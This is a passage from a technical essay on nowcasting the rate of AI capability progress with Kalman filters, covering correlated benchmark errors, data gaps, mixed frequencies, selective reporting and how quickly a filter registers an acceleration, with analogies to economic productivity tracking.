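Correlated errors are almost unavoidable in AI data, mainly because the same models produce every series. If a company's latest release is unusually strong for its date, its scores will be above the trend on most benchmarks. In Krakauer's detrended scores, the average correlation across five benchmarks was 0.71, which makes the five worth roughly 1.3 independent ones. That sample includes weak models as well as leading ones, so the correlation at the frontier could be lower.

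Models also share training data, and labs train towards the benchmarks they expect people to look at. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so counting them as separate evidence overstates the precision. About 9% of the score variation in their data was linked to who contributed the model, a larger share than was linked to its architecture. Adding SWE-bench Verified to a nowcast that already includes the ECI would be worse, because the ECI already includes those scores.

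Even the effective number of series overstates the gain for the rate. The following figures are for the single-series example, with a true rate that typically moves by 10.7 points in a year:

| Monthly data | Error in the combined reading (points) | Error in the estimated rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One series | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Three series, error correlation 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Twelve series, error correlation 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
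| Twelve series, independent errors | 0.6 | 4.6 |

When the growth rate drifts, the error in its estimate is proportional to about the fourth root of the error in the readings, so halving the reading error reduces the rate error by only about a sixth. Adding eleven series with correlated errors reduces the rate error from 6.2 to 5.8. Wrongly treating those errors as independent would give an estimated rate error of 4.6, but the true error would still be at least 5.8.

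Economic evidence supports the same conclusion. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues re-estimated their model on datasets of different sizes and compared the uncertainty in their filtered estimates of long-run growth.

| Dataset | Number of series | Trend in GDP only (percentage points) | Trend shared with consumption (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and unemployment | 2 | 0.82 | – |
| GDP and four standard indicators | 5 | 0.63 | – |
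| Baseline | 28 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Baseline with detailed breakdowns | 155 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Five series gave most of the improvement, and 155 gave a worse result than 28. Letting consumption share the trend helped more than adding 23 indicators to the set of five. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues suspect that the common factor fits GDP's own cycle less well when the dataset includes many detailed series, so the trend picks up some of the cycle. But uncertainty about the cyclical factor kept falling, from 0.76 to 0.23, so 155 series would have looked much better to a nowcaster who checked only that factor's precision.

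A more serious problem, which no formula for the effective number can fix, is that the standard model counts any shared error as part of the common factor, because it assumes that series move together only through that factor. If every major lab spent six months training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, scores would rise together without a matching rise in general ability, and the estimated rate of progress would go up. The scores alone couldn't distinguish this from real progress, but tests that labs haven't seen, or the outside checks on prices and revenue, might.

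Some shared errors are easier to deal with because they affect only part of the data. Economists often handle these with group factors. Mosley and colleagues cite a nowcasting model in which every series responds to a global factor, while real and price variables each have an extra factor. An AI version could have a factor for each lab and each type of test, such as coding or maths. A dozen short series contain too little data to estimate many of these factors, so the analyst would have to rely on priors for their size.

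A small panel is more sensible, with one broad index, one measure based on task length and perhaps two or three new tests that overlap little with either. Further effort should go into scoring models from more companies, since a tenth benchmark on the same model mostly repeats the error in the others, while a model from another lab brings a largely separate error.

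## Handling irregular dates, gaps and mixed frequencies

The small panel suggested above would almost never be complete. In October 2026, METR's time horizon chart still ended in May, although the ECI already covered later models. Revenue for the summer quarter would be published some weeks into the autumn, and a yearly figure might be eleven months old. The most recent rows of the dataset, which a nowcast depends on most, therefore have the most missing values.

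The ragged edge in economic data follows a release timetable, which AI data lack. Bańbura and colleagues list the delays for January 2011. The Philadelphia Fed's business survey came out ten days before the end of the month it described, industrial production 14 days after, and exports 43 days after. Surveys are very useful early in a quarter, when no production figures for it exist.

### Missing values

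It is tempting to cut the dataset back to the last complete month or to fill the holes by interpolation. The cut discards the newest evidence, and interpolation invents some. The Kalman filter needs neither. With an ECI score and a time horizon for the same month, and leaving out persistent gaps for simplicity, the measurement equation has two rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}y_{1,t}\\ y_{2,t}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 0.2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m_t\\ r_t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon_{1,t}\\ \varepsilon_{2,t}\end{pmatrix}$$

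If the horizon is missing, the filter deletes the second row and updates on the first. If both are missing, it predicts and skips the update. The likelihood sums only the innovations from available observations.

Some software requires a table with no missing values. In *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, Mariano and Murasawa (2000) filled the empty cells with random numbers and set the loadings there to zero. They proved that this changes the log-likelihood only by a constant, so zeros work just as well as random numbers. If the loadings aren't also set to zero, the filter will treat the filler zeros as real data and estimate a collapse.

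In the running example, the slope variance grows by $\sigma_\zeta^2=4/60=0.067$ every month, and the prediction step is the same as before: $V_m$ gains $2V_{mr}+V_r$, and $V_{mr}$ gains $V_r$. Without readings, it just repeats:

| Months without data | $V_m$ | $V_{mr}$ | $V_r$ | Error in the level (points) | Error in the rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.267 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
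| 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 6.73 | 1.40 | 0.467 | 2.6 | 8.2 |

The last figure is $12\sqrt{0.467}=8.2$. The estimated rate itself stays where it was, and the level moves up along the old slope.

If a reading arrives in the fourth month, the level variance is 10 by then and the innovation variance is 14, so the level gain is 0.71 instead of the usual 0.4. The reading cuts the error in the rate from 8.8 to 6.4, almost back to normal.

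Lee and colleagues used the same rule for weekends at Ohio State, when nobody was testing. They also treated a day as missing if it had an estimate but no usable error variance, which is sensible for a new AI model with two or three scores.

If METR publishes a horizon in December for a model that came out in September, the reading belongs in September, so the analyst should add it there and run the filter forward again. An ECI score entered three months late as if it were current would be 3.75 points too low on average, which would wrongly lower the filter's estimated rate by about 4.5 points a year.

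### Quarterly and yearly figures in a monthly model

A quarterly series enters a monthly model with two of every three months missing. Its row in the measurement equation has to match what the series measures. A snapshot, such as the number of subscribers on the last day of the quarter, equals the hidden monthly value for that day. An average equals $(m_t+m_{t-1}+m_{t-2})/3$, which on a steady trend is the level one month before the quarter ended. A total, such as revenue, is the sum of the three monthly values.

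Totals are awkward when the model uses logarithms, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Mariano and Murasawa replaced the ordinary average of the three months with the geometric one:

$$\ln Y_t=\tfrac13\left(\ln Y^*_t+\ln Y^*_{t-1}+\ln Y^*_{t-2}\right)$$

$Y_t$ is the quarterly figure and $Y^*_t$ the monthly one that nobody observes. Let $g_t=\ln Y^*_t-\ln Y^*_{t-1}$ be monthly growth. Subtracting the same expression for the previous quarter leaves three differences, each covering three months of growth. Their sum is

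$$\ln Y_t-\ln Y_{t-3}=\tfrac13 g_t+\tfrac23 g_{t-1}+g_{t-2}+\tfrac23 g_{t-3}+\tfrac13 g_{t-4}.$$

Growth between two quarters therefore depends on five months, and most on the first month of the later quarter. The weights add up to 3, since the midpoints of the two quarters are three months apart. (Bańbura and colleagues write them as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, which only rescales the hidden series.)

For example, an AI company's revenue might grow 5% a month until some time in the fourth quarter, and 10% a month after that. In logarithms, monthly growth rises from 4.9% to 9.5%.

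| First month of faster growth | Growth from Q3 to Q4 (log %) | Divided by three | True monthly rate in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 23.9 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| November | 19.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| December | 16.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Dividing the quarterly figure by three always understates the current rate, and a speed-up that begins in December barely affects the result. Because the filter accounts for the weights, it gives the fourth-quarter figure little influence on its December estimate, which improves when the first-quarter figure arrives. The geometric approximation introduces very little error even at these growth rates. In the October case, the exact figure is 24.2.

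A nowcast would use this revenue equation alongside the monthly ECI equation. The hidden state would contain the level and rate of capability and the last five values of $g_t$. Revenue should keep its own growth rate so that the model gives two monthly rates an analyst can compare, instead of a blend.

A yearly figure that measures capability directly could share the trend, but it would improve the estimate of today's rate only modestly. Suppose someone re-tests the leading models every December and measures the gain over the past twelve months with an error of 3 points. Entered correctly, as $m_t-m_{t-12}$, this figure cuts the filter's error from 6.2 points to 6.0, and even a perfect yearly figure would cut it only to 5.2. The improvement is small because the figure measures the average rate over a year, and the model allows the rate to drift by 10.7 points in that time. Treating the figure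 as a reading of today's rate would wrongly put the combined error at 2.7.

Mariano and Murasawa got a similar result when they added quarterly GDP to the four monthly series behind the Stock–Watson index, using data from 1959 to 1998. The new index had a correlation of 0.984 with their version of the old one, but it gained a clear meaning because its common factor now represented monthly GDP growth.

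*Nowcasting with signature methods* (Cohen, Lui et al., 2023) describes three other ways to mix frequencies. Bridge equations aggregate monthly predictors into quarterly values and regress the target on the result. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) estimates the weights on the monthly values from the data. The paper's own method regresses the target on geometric summaries of the data's path through time, and its errors in nowcasting U.S. GDP growth were lower than those of a dynamic factor model based on the New York Fed's. All three need a target that is eventually published, so they could predict METR's next time horizon but not the underlying rate of AI progress, which is never observed.

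### Release dates that fall anywhere

AI releases don't follow a monthly schedule. Two models may come out ten days apart and the next one ten weeks later. Cohen and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Harvey, who pointed out that a discrete-time model can handle missing observations but not irregularly spaced ones, and that writing the model in continuous time solves the problem. A daily grid with most days empty approximates a continuous-time model but takes many more steps.

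Pelagatti, Maranzano and Gatto Ronchieri (2026), in *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities*, give the continuous-time version of the smooth trend. If $\delta$ is the time since the last reading,

$$\begin{pmatrix}m\\ r\end{pmatrix}_{t+\delta}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\delta\\ 0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m\\ r\end{pmatrix}_{t}+w,\qquad \operatorname{var}(w)=\sigma_\zeta^2\begin{pmatrix}\delta^3/3&\delta^2/2\\ \delta^2/2&\delta\end{pmatrix}.$$

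The transition matrix adds $\delta$ months of growth to the level. Small shocks hit the slope continuously, so its variance grows in proportion to $\delta$. A shock $s$ months into the gap affects the level for the remaining $\delta-s$ months. Integrating $(\delta-s)^2$ over the gap gives the $\delta^3/3$ term in the level's variance, and integrating $\delta-s$ gives the $\delta^2/2$ term in its covariance with the slope. After three months the error in the rate is again 8.2 points a year.

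Starting from the usual precision of the running example, the next reading has these effects:

| Time since the last reading | Level gain | Change in the annual rate after a 3-point surprise | Error in the rate before the reading | Error after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.32 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 month | 0.40 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 75 days | 0.58 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
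| 12 months | 0.96 | 3.3 | 12.4 | 6.6 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel here. A longer gap gives the rate more time to drift, but it also lets growth build up until the measurement error is small relative to that growth.

Counting releases instead of days would badly distort the estimated rate of progress. After six months without a release, at the normal pace, the index is 7.5 points higher. A filter that treated the next release as only one month later would predict a gain of 1.25 points, leaving a prediction error of 6.25, and would raise its estimated rate by 7.5 points a year. Releases on the same day cause no problem, since the filter can update twice with no prediction step in between.

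Pelagatti and colleagues fit a smooth curve that can also jump by inserting fictitious time between two readings. The penalty for a sudden change falls roughly with the cube of the interval's length, so doubling the interval cuts the penalty to about an eighth. The total amount of extra time is fixed, so the method adds it only in the few places where it helps most. For AI, this could absorb a one-off gain like the arrival of reasoning models. With five extra months added to a one-month gap, the filter predicts a rise of 7.5 points, so a jump of that size barely alters the estimated rate. The method raised more false alarms than the rival technique it was tested against, and the simulations used to calibrate it had at least 50 observations. An AI series with 15 to 30 readings is probably too short for the method to identify the dates of jumps, although an analyst could specify one date in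 advance.

### Which release moved the estimate

A nowcast that changes every few weeks is hard to trust unless people can see why it changed. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, Bańbura and Modugno (2010) derived the method that central banks use to explain these changes. They define the news in each release as the difference between the released value and the model's forecast of it. The change in the nowcast is the sum of each release's news times its weight.

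*Just Released* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, gives an example of how new data changes a nowcast. The bank's model forecast 184,600 new American jobs for March 2016, and the official figure was 215,000. The difference of 30,400 jobs, multiplied by its weight, raised the estimate of GDP growth by 0.003 percentage points.

For several readings of the same date with independent errors, the weight of release $j$ in the monthly rate is

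$$w_j=\frac{V_{mr}^-\,\lambda_j/s_j^2}{1+V_m^-\sum_i\lambda_i^2/s_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is its loading and $s_j$ its error. Suppose three companies release models in the same week, when the estimated rate is 15 points a year. The first has an ECI score with an error of 2 points. The second usually trails by 2 points and has fewer scores, so its error is 3. The third has only a time horizon, with an error of 0.93 doublings.

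| Release | Forecast | Actual | News | Weight (points a year) | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company, ECI | 151.25 | 154.25 | +3.0 points | 0.96 per point | +2.9 |
| Second company, ECI | 149.25 | 147.75 | −1.5 points | 0.43 per point | −0.6 |
| Third company, time horizon | 12 hours | 6 hours | −1 doubling | 0.89 per doubling | −0.9 |
| Total | | | | | +1.4 |

The nowcast rises from 15.0 to 16.4. Even a horizon half as long as expected lowers the rate by less than one point because the measurement is so imprecise.

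The split depends on the order in which the figures arrive. If the same figures came out on three successive days, the first would raise the rate by 3.6 points. It would also raise the forecasts for the other two, so they would fall further short and lower the rate by 1.2 and 1.0 points. The total would be the same. Anyone publishing such a table should therefore say which releases it treats as simultaneous.

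A new record is not necessarily a significant surprise. The discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 AECI points above a trend of about 13.6 points a year through its earlier frontier models. With the running example's monthly gain, a surprise of that size would add 1.2 points a year to the estimated rate, well within its error.

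The ECI now counts METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so a table must not credit the same horizon twice. Each new fit of the ECI can also change the scores of old models, but the accounting assumes that old figures stay fixed, so a complete table would need a separate line for such corrections.

### Gaps that carry information

Everything so far assumes that a gap gives no information about the missing value. This is often reasonable, for example when an evaluator is short of staff or a company is slow to give access. The assumption also holds when the reason for the gap is already in the data. If a tester skips a model because its ECI score is low, and the nowcast includes that score, the filter has already taken it into account. The assumption fails when a value is missing because of what it would have been.

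If a company holds back any model that barely improves on its last one, a gap between releases is evidence of slow progress, but the filter keeps projecting the old rate. In the three-month gap above, the last level was 150 and the predicted level was 153.75. If the company would not release a model below 152, the effect of the gap on the estimated rate depends on how often it would also have held back a better model.

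| Assumption about the silence | Estimated rate after three months (points a year) |
|---|---|
| The gap is unrelated to capability | 15.0 |
| The company holds back half of the models above 152 | 13.4 |
| The company releases every model above 152 | 6.8 |

The range is wide because nobody outside the company knows its policy. Silence can also mean the opposite, since a company may withhold an unusually strong model for safety reasons or to use in its own research. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had a record run at the top of the ECI. A nowcast that used only record-setting scores would have received no new data during that time. Using every major release near the frontier, as recommended earlier, shortens such gaps, and publishing the nowcast under two assumptions about silence would at least show how much the estimate depends on them.

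Companies also choose which results to report. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores fill only 10.3% of a table with one cell for each configuration and benchmark. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis fills 64.2% of its own table, which covers 14 benchmarks. Where a cell in the developers' table is empty, the developer might have overlooked the benchmark or left out a bad result.

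The standard correction comes from the economist James Heckman. It uses one equation for whether a result appears and another for the result itself. If the unexplained parts of the two have a correlation of $\rho$, reported scores are too high on average by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, $\Phi(z)$ is the share of results that companies report, and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$. With $\rho=0.5$ and a spread of 2 points, the bias is 0.8 points if companies report half of their results and 1.4 if they report a fifth. A constant bias doesn't affect the rate, but a slide from a half to a fifth within a year would add 0.6 points of false progress. That is small beside 15, so selective reporting would have to be much stronger than this to create an apparent acceleration.

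Estimating $\rho$ is the hard part. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated severe selection ($\rho=0.9$) and checked how often nominal 90% intervals contained the truth where data were scarce. Ordinary methods covered it 64% of the time. Reweighting by the exact probability of being observed covered it only 43% of the time, because it changes how much each result counts but doesn't remove the bias from observing the lucky results. Heckman's method reached 89%, but only with an extra variable that affects whether a result appears and not the result itself. Without one, the simpler version of the method reached 40%. On real tables of published machine-learning results, where Howe had no such variable, 8 of 13 fits gave an impossible perfect correlation. Howe suggests using the release dates of datasets as the variable. This might work for AI companies too, because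 they can't report results on a test before it exists.

A simpler approach is to rely on scores that are published regardless of the result, which is why Epoch AI's *FAQ* presents Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards as a defence against cherry-picking. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI now use developers' own scores, and most of those are old tests such as GSM8K. Any remaining inflation is therefore mostly in the earlier part of the series, where it would make progress since then look slightly too slow. Independent leaderboards can also have this problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* found that some companies privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and could withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high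 by luck alone. The ECI leaves out rankings of this kind because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

Evaluators also choose which models to test. Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. A nowcast of the frontier doesn't need the weak models, but a disappointing release from a leading company may attract few tests and never get the four scores that the ECI requires. If the lowest sixth of releases drops out this way and the spread around the trend is 2 points, the average of the rest is 0.6 points too high. If evaluators can't keep up with the number of releases and the lowest half drops out, the average is 1.6 points too high.

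The Ohio State study shows a way to correct this. Students with symptoms took more tests than others, so the share of positive tests overstated the infection rate. Lee and colleagues weighted each result by the inverse of that student's chance of being tested before running the filter. An evaluator could do something similar by testing every apparent frontier model and a random quarter of the other major releases, then counting each of those sampled releases four times in the monthly average. This works only if the evaluator sticks to the rule. Choosing which models to test on a hunch about their quality would make the weights wrong in the way Howe's simulations show.

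Evaluators retire benchmarks once they saturate, so these gaps aren't random either, and the last scores before retirement carry little information about capability. On the hypothetical benchmark used earlier, with a slope of 3, an error of 2 percentage points in the score corresponds to about 0.7 index points when the model gets half the questions right and 4.7 when it gets 96%. If the filter receives the log-odds with an error that grows in this way, a saturated test loses its influence on the estimate before anyone retires it. Wrong answer keys can make a test saturate early. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version, so it rescaled the scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%.

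METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement is a ceiling of this kind. If the nowcast leaves out every model above that limit, the series will consist of weaker models and appear to level off. The filter can instead use "above 16 hours" as a reading, replacing the usual likelihood with the probability of exceeding the limit. In an otherwise empty month of the running example, that reading for a model forecast at 12 hours raises the estimated rate by about 1.8 points a year. Omitting it would leave the estimate unchanged and discard METR's evidence that the model was probably better than expected.

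## How long the estimate takes to register a real change

A filter that handles every gap in the data still takes time to detect faster progress, because the data don't show the rate directly. A faster rate makes the level rise a little more each month, and at first the extra rise is smaller than the error in a single reading. In the running example, a doubling of the rate from 15 to 30 points a year adds 1.25 points in the first month, while a single reading has an error of 2 points.

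### Stepping the filter through a doubling

Suppose the true rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year just after a reading, when the filter has both the level and the slope right, and ignore measurement error to isolate the delay. The next monthly reading is 1.25 points above its prediction. With gains of 0.4 for the level and 0.1 for the slope, the filter adds a tenth of that gap to its monthly slope, which raises the estimated annual rate from 15 to 16.5. The second reading is 1.88 points above its prediction, because the estimated level and slope are now both too low, and the estimate rises to 18.8. It reaches 21.2 after three readings and 23.6 after four, when it has registered more than half of the change. After seven, it has registered 91%.

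The estimate then slightly overshoots the true rate, reaching 30.6 in month 12, because the estimated level is still catching up with the true level and each positive innovation raises the estimated slope.

The recursion has an exact solution. For any size of change, the share that the filter has not yet registered after $n$ readings is

$$(1-\alpha)^{n/2}\left(\cos n\theta+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sin n\theta\right),\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{2-\alpha}.$$

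The power of $(1-\alpha)$ does most of the work. It shrinks by 23% per reading when $\alpha=0.4$ and by 11% when $\alpha=0.2$.

| Level gain $\alpha$ | Error in the estimated rate (points a year) | Readings until half of a change registers | Readings until 90% registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 19 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 4 | 7 |

With monthly readings, these counts are months. With quarterly readings, an analyst who keeps the same gains can multiply the counts by three, which gives 12 and 21 months for a gain of 0.4, and 27 and 51 months for a gain of 0.2. But the rate has three months to drift between quarterly readings, so a filter with the same assumed yearly drift should use larger gains. The level gain rises from 0.4 to about 0.69 for the filter that assumes a yearly drift of 10.7 points (the fast filter), and from 0.2 to about 0.4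 for the one that assumes 2.1 points (the slow filter).

| Filter | Readings | Half registers after | 90% registers after | Error in the rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Monthly | 4 months | 7 months | 6.2 |
| Fast | Quarterly | 6 months | 9 months | 6.6 |
| Slow | Monthly | 9 months | 17 months | 1.8 |
| Slow | Quarterly | 12 months | 21 months | 2.0 |

Using quarterly instead of monthly data adds two to four months of delay. Applying gains calculated for monthly data to quarterly data adds more, and this mistake is easy to make because software usually counts time in observations rather than dates.

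### Why no setting removes the trade-off

Old readings help average out measurement errors, but after a change they reflect the old rate. A filter that gives them more weight produces a less noisy estimate but takes longer to register the change. When the gain $\alpha$ is small, the lag is proportional to $1/\alpha$ and the error in the estimated rate to $\alpha^{3/2}$, so halving the lag roughly triples the error, as the table shows.

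A better algorithm wouldn't escape this. Imagine an observer who knows the old trend line exactly, knows the date on which the rate might have doubled, and only has to decide whether it did. After $k$ months, a doubled rate puts the index $1.25k$ points above the old line, and each reading has an error of 2. The best possible test over $n$ months has a signal, in standard errors, of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1.25\,k}{2}\right)^2},$$

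which is 0.6 after one month, 1.4 after two, 2.3 after three and 3.4 after four. So even this observer, with information no forecaster has, would wait three months for a result at the usual two-standard-error level.

Better data improve both the speed and the accuracy of the estimate. For the same assumed drift, halving the error of each reading makes the filter react about 30% sooner and reduces the error of the estimated rate by one-sixth.

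### A jump looks like a faster rate

If a company releases a model that is 5 points above the trend, the cause might be a one-off gain, after which progress continues at the old pace, or the pace itself might have risen. With only one reading after the release, both explanations fit equally well. The table shows how the filters respond in each case, again without measurement errors, when the true rate starts at 15 points a year.

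| Months after the event | Fast filter, rate doubles | Fast filter, 5-point jump | Slow filter, rate doubles | Slow filter, 5-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 24.0 | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 30.1 | 17.4 | 22.9 | 19.1 |
| 12 | 30.6 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.4 |

After four months, the fast filter gives nearly the same rate for a one-time jump as for a lasting increase in the rate. The slow filter does so after six months. In the first two months, the jump produces the higher estimate. A sharp rise in the nowcast after a single strong model is therefore poor evidence of a faster rate, much weaker than a steady climb over several releases.

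Adding a shock to the level, as in the general local linear trend, lets the filter absorb a jump. But the filter will also attribute the early months of a real speed-up to jumps, so the estimate takes longer to register it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, put forecasters in this position. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's own index, the AECI, as showing about six months of progress in two. At the index's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, the extra four months equal roughly 4.5 points, close to the jump in the table. But outside estimates that converted the score to Epoch's scale put the model about on trend.

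Todd listed four explanations. First, the reading could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it could not repeat (the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was much larger). Third, AI might be acquiring general skills for long tasks, in which case gains would keep coming faster. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. A fluke is measurement error and a one-off training run is a jump, while the last two would be changes in slope. Todd thought the fluke and the training run most plausible but could not rule out the others, and no filter could have ruled them out from one data point.

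### The productivity speed-up of the 1990s

Economists have long had this problem with American labour productivity. Output per hour of work grew by an average of about 3% a year after the Second World War, around 1.5% from 1973, and nearly 3% again in the second half of the 1990s. Hardly anyone recognised either shift at the time, because growth in a single year swings by about as much as the trend moved.

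Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, compared the forecasts that economists published with the output of a simple Kalman filter. Each year the filter moves its estimate of trend growth by a fixed share $\lambda$ of the surprise:

$$\hat g_t=\hat g_{t-1}+\lambda\,(\Delta p_t-\hat g_{t-1})$$

At the benchmark gain of $\lambda=0.115$, based on Stock and Watson's estimate for GDP, the estimate of trend productivity growth takes six annual readings to register half of a change and nineteen to register 90%. The filter is this slow partly because its model allows for jumps in the level of productivity, so it treats each surprise as a permanent one-off change in that level unless further surprises follow.

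| Estimate of trend growth (% a year), made in early | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Filter, gain 0.115, data available then | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Filter, gain 0.22, data available then | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Filter, gain 0.115, data as of 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

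By early 1999, about three years into the speed-up, neither the forecasters' estimate nor the benchmark filter's had risen by more than 0.1 percentage points from 1995. Doubling the filter's gain made its estimate worse at first, as it fell to 0.8% in 1997. The estimate later improved, and by 2004 it was well above the forecasters'.

Bad early data account for part of the delay. Official statisticians first put growth in 1996 at 0.7% and later revised it to about 2.5%. The filter also adds its own lag, because the estimate in the last row uses the corrected data and still rose by only 0.1 points in four years.

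The forecasters used many different methods, but their estimates moved with the filter's through every turning point of the period. Similarly, the President's Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate of trend growth in steps, from 2.8% in 1970 to 1.5% in 1979. People who judge trends by eye are slow to register a change for the same reason.

A model can detect a change in trend sooner when it uses several series that share that trend. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, argued from growth theory that productivity, hourly pay and consumption per hour of work should share one trend, and let that trend switch between a high-growth and a low-growth regime. Productivity data alone could not establish that a switch had happened, but with all the series the model identified the 1990s switch only about one quarter later than it would have with full hindsight. That figure is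 optimistic, because the test used revised data and parameters estimated from the whole sample, including the years after the switch.

Kahn and Rich later repeated the exercise in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), using the data that economists had each August. This version would have given a first sign of the change within a year and a conclusive one within two, well ahead of the consensus, which formed only during the 2001 recession.

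The model did much worse on the next change. It signaled slower growth in the third quarter of 2005, but in November 2006, after an upward revision to the pay data, Kahn and Rich called this a false alarm and put the probability of the low-growth regime below 5%. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) then reported that slow growth had most likely begun in 2004. The model first reached that conclusion in mid-2007, mainly because of another data revision. Its estimate wavered after strong growth in 2009 and settled again only in August 2011. The 2005 signal was probably right, so a forecaster who judged the model in 2006 would have misjudged its reliability.

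### Epoch's simulated accelerations

For AI, the most direct evidence on speed of detection comes from a simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where the true rate of progress is known. In its example settings, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and their capability rises in a straight line until 2027, then faster. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%. The method estimates capabilities from these scores alone, then fits two joined straight lines to the frontier models, with the date of the bend estimated as part of the fit. It reports an acceleration when the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, passes a threshold.

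When every model sped up and noise was at its baseline level, the method detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. On average, detection took 4.1 times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest, which was one-eighth as noisy. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, though the paper's appendix describes the narrow case as a tenth of models. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, as the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

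A delay of two to three months is shorter than that of either filter in the running example, mostly because the simulated data are much richer. If capability were directly visible and every model counted, five models a month, each with a scatter of 0.05 units, would determine the slope over three months to within about 0.18 units a year, or 5 index points a year. Three monthly readings with an error of 2 points each determine it only to within 17 points a year.

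The effect of noise matches theory. In the formula for the ideal observer, the signal grows with $n^{3/2}$ and shrinks in proportion to the noise, so the waiting time should grow with the two-thirds power of the noise. Eight times the noise should therefore make the wait $8^{2/3}=4$ times as long. By the same formula, a fourfold speed-up should take only about half as long to detect as a doubling, because it adds three times as much to the slope. The simulation did not show this reduction. A likely reason is that only a few frontier models follow the bend in the first months, and chance alone can push the slope ratio of so few points over the threshold.

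In simulated worlds with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. If a real doubling happens in one window out of ten and the method never misses it, only 23% of its alarms will be correct. The paper calls the detection rule ad hoc and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On the real scores, the rule gave a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2.

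The running example shows how much reducing false alarms would delay detecting a real change. Even if the true rate stays at 15, reading errors give the fast filter's estimate a standard deviation of 3.0 points a year and the slow filter's 0.9. Suppose an analyst sounds an alarm when the estimate exceeds 15 by some multiple of its standard deviation.

| Alarm threshold | Months with a false alarm | Fast filter passes it after a doubling in | Slow filter passes it after a doubling in |
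|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | Month 3 | Month 4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | Month 6 | Month 5 |

Raising the threshold from two to four standard deviations delays the alarm for both filters and doubles the delay for the fast one. The slow filter takes more than twice as long to measure the new rate, but it raises an alarm about as quickly as the fast filter because, although its estimate moves less, its random variation is reduced even more. When its alarm sounds in month 5, its estimate is only 18.7, so the analyst knows that the rate has risen but not that it has doubled. This favours the slow filter for early warning, but it has no advantage for measuring the new rate.

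These alarm figures are also optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old rate. Epoch's method has to estimate that rate and search for the date of the change, and every candidate date adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Delays before the first reading

All the lags described so far are measured from the first reading after a change. In AI, the change may be well under way before that reading exists.

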